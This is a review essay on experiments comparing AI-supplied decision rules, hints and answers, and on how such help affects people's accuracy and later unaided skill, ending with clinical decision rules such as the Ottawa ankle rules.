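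Qu and colleagues also interviewed eight people who saw the patterns beside the classifier's verdicts. Seven accepted the patterns that matched their existing ideas about fake reviews and rejected others. Judging rules this way protects people from silly ones, but it would lead them to reject a sound rule that looks wrong, as many players did with the tip to let the slow server cook.

### Adding an answer to a rule

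Lai and colleagues then tested whether people who already had the rules would benefit from more help. Another 480 people studied the guidelines and examples and then judged reviews with different displays. With no display, they again got about 60% right. Highlighting the ten most important words in a single colour made no significant difference. Highlighting them in red for deceptive and green for genuine raised accuracy to about 70%. Adding the model's answer did not raise it significantly further, even when people could reopen the guidelines and read that the model was about 86% accurate.

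The coloured words reveal most of the model's answer, so this result is weak evidence that trained people can do without it. The model adds up word weights to reach its answer, and the colours and shades show the direction and size of the ten largest weights. Anyone who sees eight dark red words can guess the answer. People who did see the answer still scored about 16 points below the model, so they must have rejected many correct answers.

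*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides a cleaner comparison, somewhat by accident. In its experiment, 47 trained tutors and 48 people from an online panel judged whether a tutor's praise for a pupil was effective. They all first studied guidelines on effective praise, with worked examples, and then judged 20 cases in each of five conditions. One condition had no AI. The other four showed a verdict from GPT-4, a 2023 model, either alone or with written reasons, highlighted phrases or both. The researchers chose cases on which the verdict was right 80% of the time. The no-AI and verdict-only conditions compare guidelines with guidelines plus answers. The experiment doesn't test reasons alone, because even the condition labelled "Reasoning" included the verdict.

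| | Guidelines only | Guidelines and the AI's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Tutors, cases the AI got right | 75% | 79% |
| Tutors, cases the AI got wrong | 48% | 34% |
| Tutors, all cases | 70% | 70% |
| Online panel, cases the AI got right | 78% | 87% |
| Online panel, cases the AI got wrong | 46% | 25% |
| Online panel, all cases | 71% | 74% |

Chen and colleagues published the figures for all cases and for those the AI got wrong, and the remaining rows are calculated from these. The answers improved accuracy on most cases and reduced it on the rest. For the tutors, the two effects almost cancelled out. With guidelines alone, both groups performed close to chance on the cases GPT-4 misjudged, presumably because those cases were hard for everyone. With the answers, their accuracy on these cases was well below chance.

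Adding written reasons increased the share of wrong verdicts that people followed, from 66% to 75% among tutors and from 76% to 80% in the online panel. The reasons also added several seconds to each decision without significantly raising accuracy. As with the ingredient lists, a sensible-sounding reason seems to have made a wrong verdict more convincing. The guidelines came from research on teaching, so the experiment compares a human rule with the same rule plus an AI's answers. It had no group that received answers without guidelines.

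### Evidence for every possible verdict

Another way to withhold the answer is to show people the evidence for and against each verdict they might reach. Its advocates call this hypothesis-driven support. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version in which 302 people judged whether 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, would sell for a low, medium or high price. The display covered six features, such as age, location and quality of construction, and gave each a weight of evidence:

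weight of feature *x* for hypothesis *h* = log [*P*(*x* given *h*) ÷ *P*(*x* given not *h*)]

Suppose 40% of expensive houses are excellently built, compared with 10% of other houses. The ratio is 4, and its natural logarithm, 1.39, is the weight of excellent construction as evidence for a high price. A feature equally common in both groups has a weight of 0, and a negative weight counts against a high price. If the features are independent, their weights can be added.

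One group saw the model's answer and the evidence for it. A second group saw the same evidence but not the answer. The third group saw the evidence for all three prices but no answer.

| | Verdict and its evidence | Evidence for the hidden verdict | Evidence for all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was right | 82% | 59% | 76% |
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
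| Brier score (error in stated probabilities, lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Merely hiding the verdict made people agree with the model less often, whether it was right or wrong. They could not tell which price the evidence supported. When Le and colleagues asked a separate set of 95 people to explain their choices, those with the hidden verdict mostly ignored the evidence and relied on the house's features. Showing evidence for all three prices worked better. If agreement counts as following advice, *d′* is about 0.61 for that group, compared with 0.28 for people who saw the verdict and 0.12 for people with the hidden verdict.

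But participants who see the evidence for every price can still work out the model's prediction. The model picks the price with the highest total weight, and they can do the same by comparing the three displays. For one house, all the evidence favoured a medium price. Every participant who saw that display chose medium, but the correct answer was high. Withholding the model's prediction doesn't protect people when the evidence favours the wrong answer, and a misleading rule would presumably have the same effect.

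In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) found less benefit from a similar approach. They showed 290 people sets of 16 words, some chosen to mislead, and asked whether a particular theme connected some of the words. The AI help came from GPT-4 and was right 70% of the time. Of the five groups, one had no help, one had only a recommendation, one had a recommendation with an explanation, one had a recommendation with a tool for exploring other interpretations, and one had only the tool.

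Neither accuracy nor *d′* differed significantly between the groups, but the criterion *c* did. Here, *c* measures how much evidence people wanted before they declared a theme present. It was about 1.16 without help, which is very cautious, and 0.19 to 0.34 lower in the three groups with recommendations. With the exploring tool alone, it was not significantly different from no help. People using that tool took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for people given a plain recommendation.

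Benk and Miller call the lower criterion a hidden bias and warn that a forensic analyst with the same bias would accuse more innocent people. Whether a lower criterion does harm depends on how high people's criterion was to begin with and how serious each kind of mistake is. Someone with a *d′* of 1 and a *c* of 1.16 spots 25% of the themes that are present and wrongly reports 5% of those that are absent. If *c* falls to 0.82, she spots 37% and wrongly reports 9%. She is better off with the lower criterion when themes are present half the time and both mistakes matter equally, but she may not be in a murder inquiry.

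Participants who knew more about this kind of puzzle had a higher *d′*, but their criterion did not differ. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices. The participants were members of the public, so the experiment is weak evidence about forensic analysts or other professionals.

### Information or a recommendation in emergency care

In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested 35 trauma doctors and other clinicians. The participants listened to 12 simulated reports on injured children and decided, under time pressure, whether each child needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. They had no AI help in three cases. In another three, a display collected the vital signs and examination findings during the report. In the remaining six, the display did the same and then gave risk estimates and a recommendation on each decision.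 A quarter of the recommendations were wrong.

The odds of a correct decision were 1.80 times as high with information and recommendations as with no help (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). With information alone they were 1.26 times as high (0.79 to 1.98), so the true effect could have been zero or substantial. The difference between the two kinds of help was not significant either, so the experiment gives some reason to add recommendations but doesn't show that adding them works better than information alone.

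The timing of people's answers raises another doubt. The recommendations appeared only when the report ended, and in 134 of 408 decisions the participant had already moved on to the next case. Of the answers that people settled on before the report ended, 64% were right in the cases with recommendations and 55% in those with information alone, although the two displays were identical up to that point. Part of the gap arises because the 64% figure leaves out mistakes that people corrected after seeing a recommendation, but there were too few of these to explain all of it. The rest may be due to chance or slightly easier cases, which could also explain some of the overall benefit.

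Clinicians who saw a recommendation seldom changed their minds. When it correctly contradicted their initial decision, they switched in 15 of 66 cases, a relative AI reliance of 23%. When it wrongly contradicted a correct decision, they kept their decision in 29 of 31 cases, a relative self-reliance of 94%. They were therefore much more likely to ignore good advice than to follow bad advice. Twelve of the 35 said they had ignored the recommendations altogether, several because they thought them too crude for decisions of this kind.

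### Being told where to think in chess

*Action vs. attention signals for human-AI collaboration* (Poulidis, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of computer help in chess, with about 300 players from 55 countries, 36 of whom held master titles. In some games, a program showed players the best move at critical moments. In others, it only told them that the moment was critical, and they had to find the move themselves. Players also played some games without help.

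Alerts and recommended moves both improved play at the flagged moment, and recommended moves improved it more. After a recommended move, however, players made more mistakes and took longer over their next moves, while after an alert they played better than before. Poulidis and colleagues call the decline after recommendations the "uncharted waters" effect and argue that the ready-made move interrupted players' thinking.

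Another explanation is that the recommended move led to a harder position. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues point out in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* that a strong program picks the best move on the assumption that equally strong play will follow, which a human player may not manage. An amateur who is told to sacrifice a bishop may not know how to continue the attack. To separate the explanations, researchers could compare players who found the move themselves with players who were told it and reached the same position, but those who found it would probably be stronger players. A better test would be to recommend moves that lead to positions the player can handle and see whether the later mistakes persist.

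An alert also differs considerably from a decision rule. A rule such as "before you attack, check whether your king is safe" applies to any game and describes what to do, whereas an alert only marks a particular position as deserving attention, which reveals that there is something to find. Because the program's moves were almost always right, the experiment could not show whether players would have caught a bad one.

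### Why the results differ

How well rules work compared with answers depends largely on whether people can judge the case themselves. In the food experiment, people without AI got 46% of plates right, slightly worse than a coin toss, so an answer that was right three times in four was bound to help. With hotel reviews, people given rules scored at least 20 points below the model. A rule leaves most of the judging to the person, so it does little for someone who can barely judge the case. But people can catch a mistake without mastering the whole task. The photographs of fries helped people who knew nothing about fat content, because they could see that the plate in front of them held something else.

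Expertise makes limited help more useful. Strong chess players got more than 70% as much benefit from alerts as from being shown the move, and weaker players got less. Expertise also seems to make people less willing to accept an answer, as with the trauma clinicians. In the praise experiment, the tutors followed the AI less than the online panel did, whether it was right or wrong. But without the AI, the tutors were no more accurate than the panel, so their independence may have reflected confidence more than skill.

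Which form of help works better can depend on how often the AI is wrong. Le and colleagues chose houses on which the model was wrong half the time, which favours any display that makes people agree with the model less. Compared with people who saw the model's verdict, people who saw evidence for all three possible prices agreed with the model 6.6 percentage points less often when it was right and 20.6 points less often when it was wrong. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate model, those shown the evidence would get more houses right only if the model was wrong on more than about 24% of them. That threshold is a low estimate, because a person who rejects a wrong price can still choose the other wrong one.

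For the praise experiment, the same calculation instead favors adding answers to the guidelines. Adding them helps the tutors as long as the AI is wrong on fewer than about 24% of cases, and the online panel as long as it is wrong on fewer than about 29%. The AI was wrong on 20%, so adding answers helped slightly. The benefit might be much larger with a current model that made half as many mistakes, unless people also became less watchful.

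### How close these experiments come to comparing rules with answers

None of them isolates the effect of getting a rule in place of an answer. The table starts with the nearest.

| Experiment | What it compares | What keeps it from being a direct test |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, first two conditions | Guidelines with guidelines plus answers | The guidelines came from people, and nobody had answers alone |
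| Lai and colleagues, second experiment | Coloured words with coloured words plus answers, after training on rules | The colours reveal most of the answer |
| Lai and colleagues, first experiment | Guidelines with examples and with no training | No group had answers |
| Liu | AI-written rules with no help | No group had answers |
| Buçinca and colleagues | Answers backed by ingredient lists with answers backed by examples | Everyone who had a rule also had the answer |
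| Le and colleagues, Benk and Miller | Evidence about the case with recommendations | The help was specific to each case |
| Mastrianni and colleagues | Information with information plus recommendations | The help was specific to each case |
| Poulidis and colleagues | Alerts with recommended moves | An alert is not a rule, and the advice was almost never wrong |

Liu's experiment would need the fewest changes. It lacks a group that sees GPT-4o mini's verdict on each story, a group that sees the verdicts that the three rules imply, and a known number of exceptions to those rules, such as carefully proofread human stories and slangy AI ones.

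## Tests of independent judgment after the AI is removed

Even with those changes, such an experiment would show only how people judge while the rules are in front of them. Suppose the reviewer keeps her rule about untraceable sources on a card beside her screen. She would reject the same texts whether she had learned why a missing source matters or was just following the card. The kitchen players got faster from round to round, but they also kept their tip until the end. To find out what the reviewer has learned, a researcher has to take the card away and give her new texts.

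The researcher also needs a comparison group. Suppose reviewers judge 90% of texts correctly with the card and 75% without it. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) points out that a drop like this may show only that people have lost a useful tool. The card has weakened their judgment only if they now do worse than similar reviewers who never had it. Even equal scores can mislead if the test contains no exceptions to the card's rule, because reviewers who had the card may still be following the rule from memory.

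The studies below mostly compare answers with hints, explanations or no help, so they offer only indirect evidence about rules. None of them took an AI-written rule away from people, tested them on exceptions to the rule and compared them with people who had received answers.

### Brief help and later persistence

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the two experiments on fractions, some participants practised with GPT-5, a 2025 model, in a sidebar. The researchers had already given it each problem and its solution, so participants could get the answer just by typing "answer?". After 11 or 12 problems the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone. The third experiment used reading comprehension questions.

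| Task | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI help and after none | Skipped, after AI help and after none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 307 | 57% and 73% | 20% and 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% and 77% | 10% and 7% (not significant) |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% and 89% | 8% and 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the loss. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three practice problems, but people with the AI could meet that threshold by copying its answers. The exclusions removed 41 of 163 people without AI and only 6 of 191 with it, so more weak solvers stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers screened people with an unaided pretest instead, and the gap was 6 points, down from 16 in the first.

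The comparison groups practised without AI during the session, so the people with AI may have missed a chance to improve rather than lost skill they already had. Either way, they ended up less able to work alone than the comparison groups.

After the second experiment, 61% of participants who had AI said they had used it mainly to get answers, 27% for hints or clarification, and 12% not at all. Those who used it for answers solved 65% of the test problems and skipped 13%. Those who used it for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, about the same as participants without AI. The groups had not differed significantly on the pretest.

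This is weaker evidence for hints than it looks, because people chose for themselves how to use the AI. The 37 people who said they never used it solved 89% of the test problems, 12 points more than the control group, and the AI is unlikely to have caused that difference. They were probably more motivated or better at fractions than three easy pretest problems could show, and the people who asked for answers may have been less motivated. The randomised comparison supports a smaller effect than the 12-point gap between people who asked for answers and the control group. If the AI had no effect on people who didn't use it, the six-point loss across the whole AI group implies a loss of about seven points among those who did.

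The skipping matters for rules because spotting an exception takes effort beyond applying the rule. A reviewer who gives up easily will search for the pamphlet, find nothing and stop. But these participants' pay did not depend on correct answers, and they took the test straight after practice, so the experiments can't show whether people give up sooner at work or a week later.

### Hints and answers in randomised experiments

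Researchers can avoid self-selection by deciding who gets hints and who gets answers. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and colleagues did this in a Turkish high school with GPT-4, a 2023 model. Some mathematics classes practised with a chatbot that would give answers, some with one that gave hints instead, and some without AI. Minutes later, all the students took an exam on similar problems without help.

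During practice, a chatbot that gave answers raised marks by 13.7 points out of 100, and a tutor that gave hints raised them by 36.1. On the exam, students who had used the chatbot scored 5.4 points lower than students who had practiced without AI, and those who had used the tutor scored 0.4 points lower. The original paper treated the 5.4-point difference as evidence of harm.

Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed the data and found the evidence weaker than it had looked. The experiment had 2,848 student sessions but only 44 classrooms, and students who share a classroom and a teacher tend to get similar results. With methods suited to so few classrooms, the chatbot's effect on the exam could be anything from a loss of 12.4 points to a gain of 1.5. The difference between the chatbot and the tutor is also uncertain. The firmest result is that the tutor's 36-point gain in practice led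 to no detectable gain on the exam minutes later, and the data rule out an exam benefit of more than about 3 points.

*The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education* (Technical University of Munich, 2026) reports a similar result from an experiment with 275 students. They worked on a programming task with an AI tutor that gave hints but not full solutions, with ChatGPT, or with ordinary web resources. Both AI groups wrote better programs than the web group, but neither learned more about the concepts or became better at understanding code. Only the AI tutor raised students' interest in the task. The university warns in its summary that easy access to solutions leads to less learning, but the students with ChatGPT did not learn significantly less than the others.

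A hint, like a rule, leaves the last step to the learner. Suppose a pupil has to subtract 1/3 from 5/6, and the tutor asks what would give the two fractions the same denominator. The pupil still has to do the subtraction, but the tutor has already recognised what this problem needs, and the hint doesn't help with the next problem unless the pupil generalises from it. The rule "before you add or subtract fractions, give them the same denominator" covers every such problem, and the pupil has to see when it applies. Unlike most advice about judging texts, that rule also has no exceptions. The two classroom studies therefore test what happens when an AI withholds the answer, but not what happens when it supplies a rule.

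Giving people less of the answer does not reliably teach them more. In *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), 132 people used clues to put six objects in order. During the middle phase, one group could ask a simulated AI for the position of one object in each puzzle, another could ask for three, and a third had no AI. In the unaided test afterwards, the group that could see three positions did about as well as the group without AI. The group that could see only one did worse, though the difference may be due to chance (*p* = 0.08). Perhaps seeing one position interrupted people's reasoning without helping them move forward.

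Wu and colleagues also compared 24 heavy users of the AI with people of similar starting ability who had not used it. In the unaided test, the heavy users placed an average of 4.15 objects correctly and took about 116 seconds per puzzle, compared with 4.99 objects and 78 seconds for the non-users. The two groups may still have differed in motivation, which is also a weakness of the comparison between people who asked GPT-5 for answers and people who asked it for hints.

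### An explanation with and without the answer

The experiments in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) come closer to testing AI-supplied rules. People looked at pairs of meals and decided which contained more fat, protein, carbohydrate or fibre. Each question depended on a general fact, such as "Avocados are a significant source of fat". For each fact, people answered one question alone, one with some form of help or feedback, and later a third alone about different meals. The simulated AI was always right.

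The table shows how much people improved from the first question to the third, as a share of the greatest possible improvement. Everyone also received two kinds of feedback without AI, each on different facts. With one, people learned only whether they were right, and with the other they also got the explanation.

| AI help with the second question | Learning with AI | Learning when told only right or wrong | Learning when told right or wrong, with the explanation |
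|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and explanation | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Own decision, then answer and explanation | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation only | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

In Gajos and Mamykina's experiments, people who received the AI's answer with an explanation learned no more than people who were only told whether they were right. This held even when they had to decide first, a step designers often recommend to reduce over-reliance. People who saw the same kind of explanation without an answer learned about as much as people who received an expert's explanation of their result. While they had the AI's help, their decisions also improved at least as much (0.42) as those of people who saw an answer (0.34 and 0.39). Gajos and Mamykina repeated the explanation-only experiment with new participants and found the same pattern.

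"Avocados are a significant source of fat" is nearly a decision rule, because it applies to any meal and the person has to work out what it implies for the two plates. But the AI showed each fact beside a relevant meal, so people didn't have to recognise when it applied. They also never saw an exception, such as a sliver of avocado on one plate and a pile of fried chicken on the other.

Some of the difference may also have come from the screen design, because green arrows pointed to the explanation when it appeared alone but to the correct meal when the AI gave an answer. The three kinds of AI help were tested in separate experiments with different participants, so each row needs its own baselines. The session took about six minutes, so nobody knows whether the learning lasted. People who said they enjoy effortful thinking learned more from the explanation alone than people who don't (0.39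 against 0.26), so withholding the answer may suit some people better than others.

Explanations about one case seem to teach people less about the next. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) followed 67 people for a month in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*. Participants judged whether news headlines and their images were real, then discussed each item with a chatbot built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The chatbot searched the web and argued for the right verdict. Accuracy rose by 21% on average during these sessions. When participants judged new items alone right after the dialogues, their accuracy was 15.3% lower in week 4 than at the start.

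That decline is weak evidence that the chatbot damaged anyone's judgment. As *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) notes, the study had no group without AI, so the later items may have been harder or the participants more bored. Participants also judged items alone at the start of each session, before any dialogue, and their accuracy on those items did not change significantly. A lasting loss of skill should have lowered accuracy there too. The evidence better supports the conclusion that a month of persuasive, mostly correct dialogues taught people little about judging the next item. The chatbot gave them facts about a particular explosion or court case, which don't help them judge a picture of a flood.

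### Rules that people absorb from answers

People can also learn an unstated rule from an AI's answers. Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, taught 86 medical students to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of dark and light cells. In one version, the correct rule was that a sample was positive if more than half of its cells were dark. The students practised this rule, and then half of them classified 60 samples with advice from a simulated AI. The AI was right on 50 samples but wrongly labelled all ten samples with 40% dark cells as positive. Nobody told the students whether their answers were right.

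Everyone then classified 25 more samples without the AI. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues report that, on samples with 40% dark cells, students who had seen the AI's advice were wrong 26% of the time, compared with 1% for the others. The advised students also carried the error over to a kind of sample they had not seen before, in which exactly half the cells were dark and the rule gave no answer. On these samples they chose the verdict that fitted the AI's error 76% of the time, compared with 39% for the others. On the remaining samples the advised students made slightly fewer mistakes (about 0% against 2%).

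Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues observe that one change could explain all of this. If the students had lowered the share of dark cells they required, they would have become more confident about truly positive samples and more often wrong about samples just under half dark. Taken at face value, the figures mean that the new threshold adds 2 points of accuracy on most samples and removes 25 on samples with 40% dark cells. It improves overall accuracy only if those samples make up less than about 7% of the total, and they made up 17% of the AI's practice set.

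The original significance tests treated each student's answers as if they came from different people, so they overstate the certainty of these results. But the gap on the 40% samples is very large, and *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) had reported the same effect in three earlier experiments with the general public and university students. The medical students' results are worrying for rules in particular, because the students had the correct rule in words and had practised it, yet an AI's unexplained answers still led some of them to depart from it. Most kept to the rule, judging by their correct answers on about three-quarters of the 40% samples.

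People who receive only answers may also learn an unwritten rule from them, which complicates any comparison of rules with answers.

Cabitza and Vicente (2026) tested whether people can pick up a useful hidden rule in the same way. Medical students diagnosed simulated cases, some of which depended on a criterion that the researchers had not taught them. One group saw the AI's advice, another saw the advice with the AI's confidence, and a third learned after each case whether they and the AI had been right. Working without help on 30 later cases that depended on the hidden criterion, the group with feedback got 55.8% right, compared with 48.0% for the group that had seen only advice and 46.2% for the group that had seen advice with confidence. Cabitza and Vicente took this as a sign that the students had learned the criterion.

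Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues raise a simpler possibility. All 30 hidden-criterion cases were positive, so students would also have scored higher if they had merely become readier to say "positive". In signal detection terms, the feedback may have changed their response criterion and not their sensitivity. The other results fit this objection. On the 40 cases that followed criteria the students already knew, the feedback group did worse than the others (74.2% against 78.3% and 80.1%), and over all 70 cases the three groups were almost level, at 65% to 66%. A better test would include negative cases that looked like the hidden-criterion cases but lacked the decisive sign, because only students who had learned the criterion would reject them.

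### A model of checking and retention

Trattner offers a formal account of why some practice has lasting effects. In his setting, a person sees an AI's verdict while judging whether evidence supports a claim, then reads a correct explanation from another source. Suppose the claim is that a sports drink helps people who rarely exercise, but the only trial was in trained athletes. The relevant rule is that a finding may not hold for people unlike those studied. A check is any attempt, even a failed one, to apply this rule to the evidence before reading the explanation.

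The model begins with how reliable the AI seems:

perceived reliability = (*κr* + *m*) ÷ (*κ* + *n*)

Here *r* is the reliability people have been told to expect, *m* is the number of verdicts that have proved right out of *n* so far, and *κ* is the weight people give the original statement, measured in verdicts. If someone hears that the AI is right 80% of the time, gives that statement the weight of 5 verdicts, and then sees 15 right verdicts in a row, her estimate rises to (4 + 15) ÷ 20, or 95%. The more reliable the AI seems, the less likely she is to check, but she has to check every time if she can't complete the task by copying the verdict, as when she must say which change to the trial would alter the conclusion.

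Each check leaves a memory trace with a weight of 1. An explanation that she reads without checking leaves a trace with a smaller weight, *ε*. The strength of the rule in memory is

strength = ln(*b* + Σ *w* × age^(−*d*))

where *b* reflects what she knew before, *w* is the weight of each trace, age is the time since she laid it down, and *d* is how fast it fades. Traces fade faster when the rule was already fresh in her mind, so practice spread over several weeks lasts longer than the same practice in one sitting. The stronger the rule, the more likely it is to come to mind when a new claim calls for it.

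Trattner simulated 24 practice claims over three weekly sessions and an unaided test 90 days later. The figures are the model's output and are not based on human data.

| Practice | Share of claims checked | Gain in later accuracy over the first row (median) |
|---|---|---|
| AI always right, verdict can be copied | 16% | |
| AI said to err but never does, verdict can be copied | 40% | 2.4 points |
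| AI errs as often as stated, verdict can be copied | 57% | 3.6 points |
| AI always right, task requires a check | 100% | 5.8 points |

The model implies a difference between AI-written rules and AI answers, although it does not compare them. A reviewer with a rule and no verdict has nothing to copy, so she has to check each text. If she practises on eight texts, she forms traces with a total weight of 8, ignoring forgetting. A colleague who sees the verdicts of an AI she trusts checks 16% of the texts and reads the explanations of the rest, each of which leaves a trace of weight *ε*. Her total is 1.95 if *ε* is 0.1 and 5.3 if it is 0.6, so the advantage of the rule is much smaller at the higher value. Trattner concedes that novices often learn well from reading explanations, so a beginner might lose little by seeing the verdicts.

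Under the model, once a task forces people who practise rules to check, warning them that the AI is fallible should not affect what they remember, because every check counts the same whatever prompted it. If doubt also makes people check more thoroughly, as in a rival account, the warning should improve their memory. An experiment to test these predictions would have to be large. In the simulations, doubling what a doubtful person learns from each check added only about 0.9 points, and ruling out a difference of 2 points would take roughly 530 people per group.

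Practice should also help only with the practised rule. A reviewer who has learned to look for missing sources should not get better at spotting misquotation or start rejecting sound texts. If she rejects more of everything, she has become warier without learning the rule. In the simulations, a modest rise in general caution lowered scores by 9.8 points on claims that deserved acceptance and raised them by 4.3 points each on claims that deserved rejection and claims that deserved suspended judgment. On a test made up mostly of faulty texts, this caution would look like skill, as may have happened on the hidden-criterion test.

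The model leaves out some of what matters most for rules at work. It assumes that a correct explanation follows every case, and it doesn't describe how people recognise which rule a new case calls for. It also doesn't cover what happens to skills people already have, so it can't show whether relying on the card makes an experienced reviewer worse.

### When rules preserve skill and when they install an error

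A rule is most likely to preserve a person's skill when she has to examine each case herself and then finds out from an independent source whether she was right. The nutrition experiments support each condition separately. People learned when they had to work out what an explanation implied, and also when they received a correct explanation after giving their own answer. A reviewer who rejects the pamphlet text and hears the next day that every fact in it was true can start to see where her rule stops working.

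Without that correction, the same effort may do harm. If checking strengthens a sound rule in memory, it presumably strengthens a faulty one too. A reviewer who wrongly rejects 30 local histories without feedback would then have practised the mistake 30 times. The medical students also got no feedback, and the AI's advice was right often enough to seem trustworthy. Under such conditions, a reviewer's unaided scores could even improve if the test contained few exceptions to the rule.

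An editor can correct a written rule, but he could discover the students' shifted threshold only by testing them on the right samples. It is less certain that correcting the card would also change the reviewer's habits. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Corbett and Tangen (2026) in which an AI argued 125 people out of a firmly held misconception about psychology. On a 100-point scale, their belief in it was 37 points lower than that of people who had chatted with an AI about a neutral topic, and still 21 points lower two months later. A correction can therefore partly last, but these people only had to give up a belief, while a reviewer would also have to stop doing what she had practised on hundreds of texts.

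## How professionals use statistical decision rules in practice

Most of the experiments described so far lasted minutes. Doctors have used rules derived from data for decades, so their experience can show what happens once a rule becomes routine. However, it is only an analogy to AI-supplied rules. Researchers built most of these medical rules with conventional statistics and tested them on new patients over several years, whereas a chatbot can produce an untested rule in seconds. The users are also trained professionals who can examine the patient themselves, and the studies mostly compare a rule with usual care rather than with supplied answers.

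### The Ottawa ankle rules

Most people who go to hospital with an injured ankle have no fracture, but hospitals used to X-ray nearly all of them. In the early 1990s, Canadian researchers developed the Ottawa ankle rules to reduce these X-rays. According to *Traumatic Ankle Injuries in the Emergency Department*, a recent audit of hospital records, a doctor should order an ankle X-ray only if the patient

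- cannot walk four steps, both straight after the injury and in the emergency department, or
- has bone tenderness along the last six centimetres of the back edge of the fibula or tibia (the two lower-leg bones), or over the malleoli, the bony bumps on either side of the ankle.

A companion rule covers the foot. These are decision rules in the full sense because the doctor has to watch the patient walk, press on the bone and work out what the rule implies.

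*Decision rules for the use of radiography in acute ankle injuries* (1993) describes how the researchers refined the rules by applying recursive partitioning to 20 possible signs of a fracture. This method repeatedly splits patients into groups by whichever sign best separates those with fractures from the rest. In a test on 453 further patients, the refined rules identified all 50 ankle fractures, and the researchers estimated that using them could cut ankle X-rays by 34%. But applying the rules takes some judgment. When doctors applied an earlier version of the ankle rule to 116 patients, their interpretations agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.56).

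The Ottawa ankle rules lead to needless X-rays far more often than they miss fractures. Yazdani, Jahandideh and Ghofrani tested them on 200 patients in *Validation of the Ottawa Ankle Rules in Iran* (2006). The rules caught all 37 fractures but would have avoided an X-ray for only about 40% of the patients without an ankle fracture.

### Effects on X-ray use

In the first trial, *Implementation of the Ottawa ankle rules* (1994), ankle X-rays fell by 28% at the hospital that adopted the rules and rose slightly at a comparison hospital. Stiell, Wells and colleagues then taught the rules to more than 200 doctors at eight Canadian hospitals, using a one-hour lecture, pocket cards and posters (*Multicentre trial to introduce the Ottawa ankle rules for use of radiography*, 1995). The share of patients sent for an ankle X-ray fell from 82.8% in a year before the training to 60.9% in a year after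 it, and the drop was significant at every hospital. Patients without a fracture spent an average of 54 minutes in the emergency department if they had no X-ray and 87 minutes if they had one.

Neither trial assigned hospitals to the rules at random. *Implementation of the Ottawa ankle rules in France* (Auleley, Ravaud and colleagues, 1997) reports a trial that did, using five Paris emergency departments that had been X-raying about 98% of patients. During the trial, the departments that introduced the rules X-rayed 78.9% of patients, while the others X-rayed 99%.

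The Ottawa Ankle Rules do not always reduce the number of X-rays. *Systematic review of the effects of care provided with and without diagnostic...* (Sanders, Rathbone and colleagues, 2017), a review of randomised trials of medical rules, describes a Canadian trial in which staff applied the rules as soon as patients arrived. Patients who met the criteria went for an X-ray and the rest had the usual examination, but the number of X-ray requests did not differ from standard care. Some hospitals were also slow to adopt the rules. A Brazilian hospital studied in *Implementation of Ottawa Ankle Rules in University Hospital Emergency Room* (Schiper, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2023) still X-rayed every patient with a sprained ankle. After it adopted the rules, 58 of 85 patients had X-rays.

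### Compliance and overrides at the bedside

The Canadian doctors filled in a form for 77.1% of their patients. In these cases they interpreted the ankle rule accurately 97.1% of the time and complied with it 95.3% of the time. The true rates were probably lower, because doctors who were too busy to fill in the form may also have been too busy to apply the rule. If doctors ignored the rule whenever they skipped the form, compliance across all patients was only about 73%.

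Doctors ordered X-rays that were unnecessary under the rules in 4.9% of cases, and only occasionally because the patient insisted. Some of these overrides were right. Stiell and colleagues report that doctors found six important fractures after interpreting the rules as negative but ordering an X-ray anyway, mostly because they saw gross swelling. Swelling can make it impossible to feel the bone, so these doctors had a good reason to think the rules were unreliable for those patients.

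If the 4.9% refers to the 5,003 patients with forms, doctors overrode the rules about 245 times to find those six fractures, ordering roughly 40 needless X-rays for each fracture found. The overrides introduced far more errors than they corrected, so they did harm if all errors count equally. But a needless X-ray costs some money and takes half an hour. If missing a fracture is more than 40 times as bad as that, the doctors were right to override as often as they did.

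In this trial, mistakes in applying the rules led to more missed fractures than the rules themselves did. Of 1,301 patients who went home without an X-ray and whom the researchers later reached, seven turned out to have a fracture. The doctor had applied the rules correctly in only one of these cases. The most common errors of interpretation were disregarding tenderness on the inner side of the ankle and not pressing along the full six centimetres of the fibula. All seven patients healed without lasting effects.

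### A probability or an instruction

The ankle rules recommend an action, but many medical scores only estimate a risk. Reilly and Evans (2006) distinguish the two in *Translating Clinical Research into Clinical Practice*. As *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* summarizes the distinction, an assistive rule gives the probability of a disease or outcome and leaves the decision to the clinician, while a directive rule recommends a test or treatment. Reilly and Evans also point out that researchers have formally tested very few rules of either kind for their effect on patient care.

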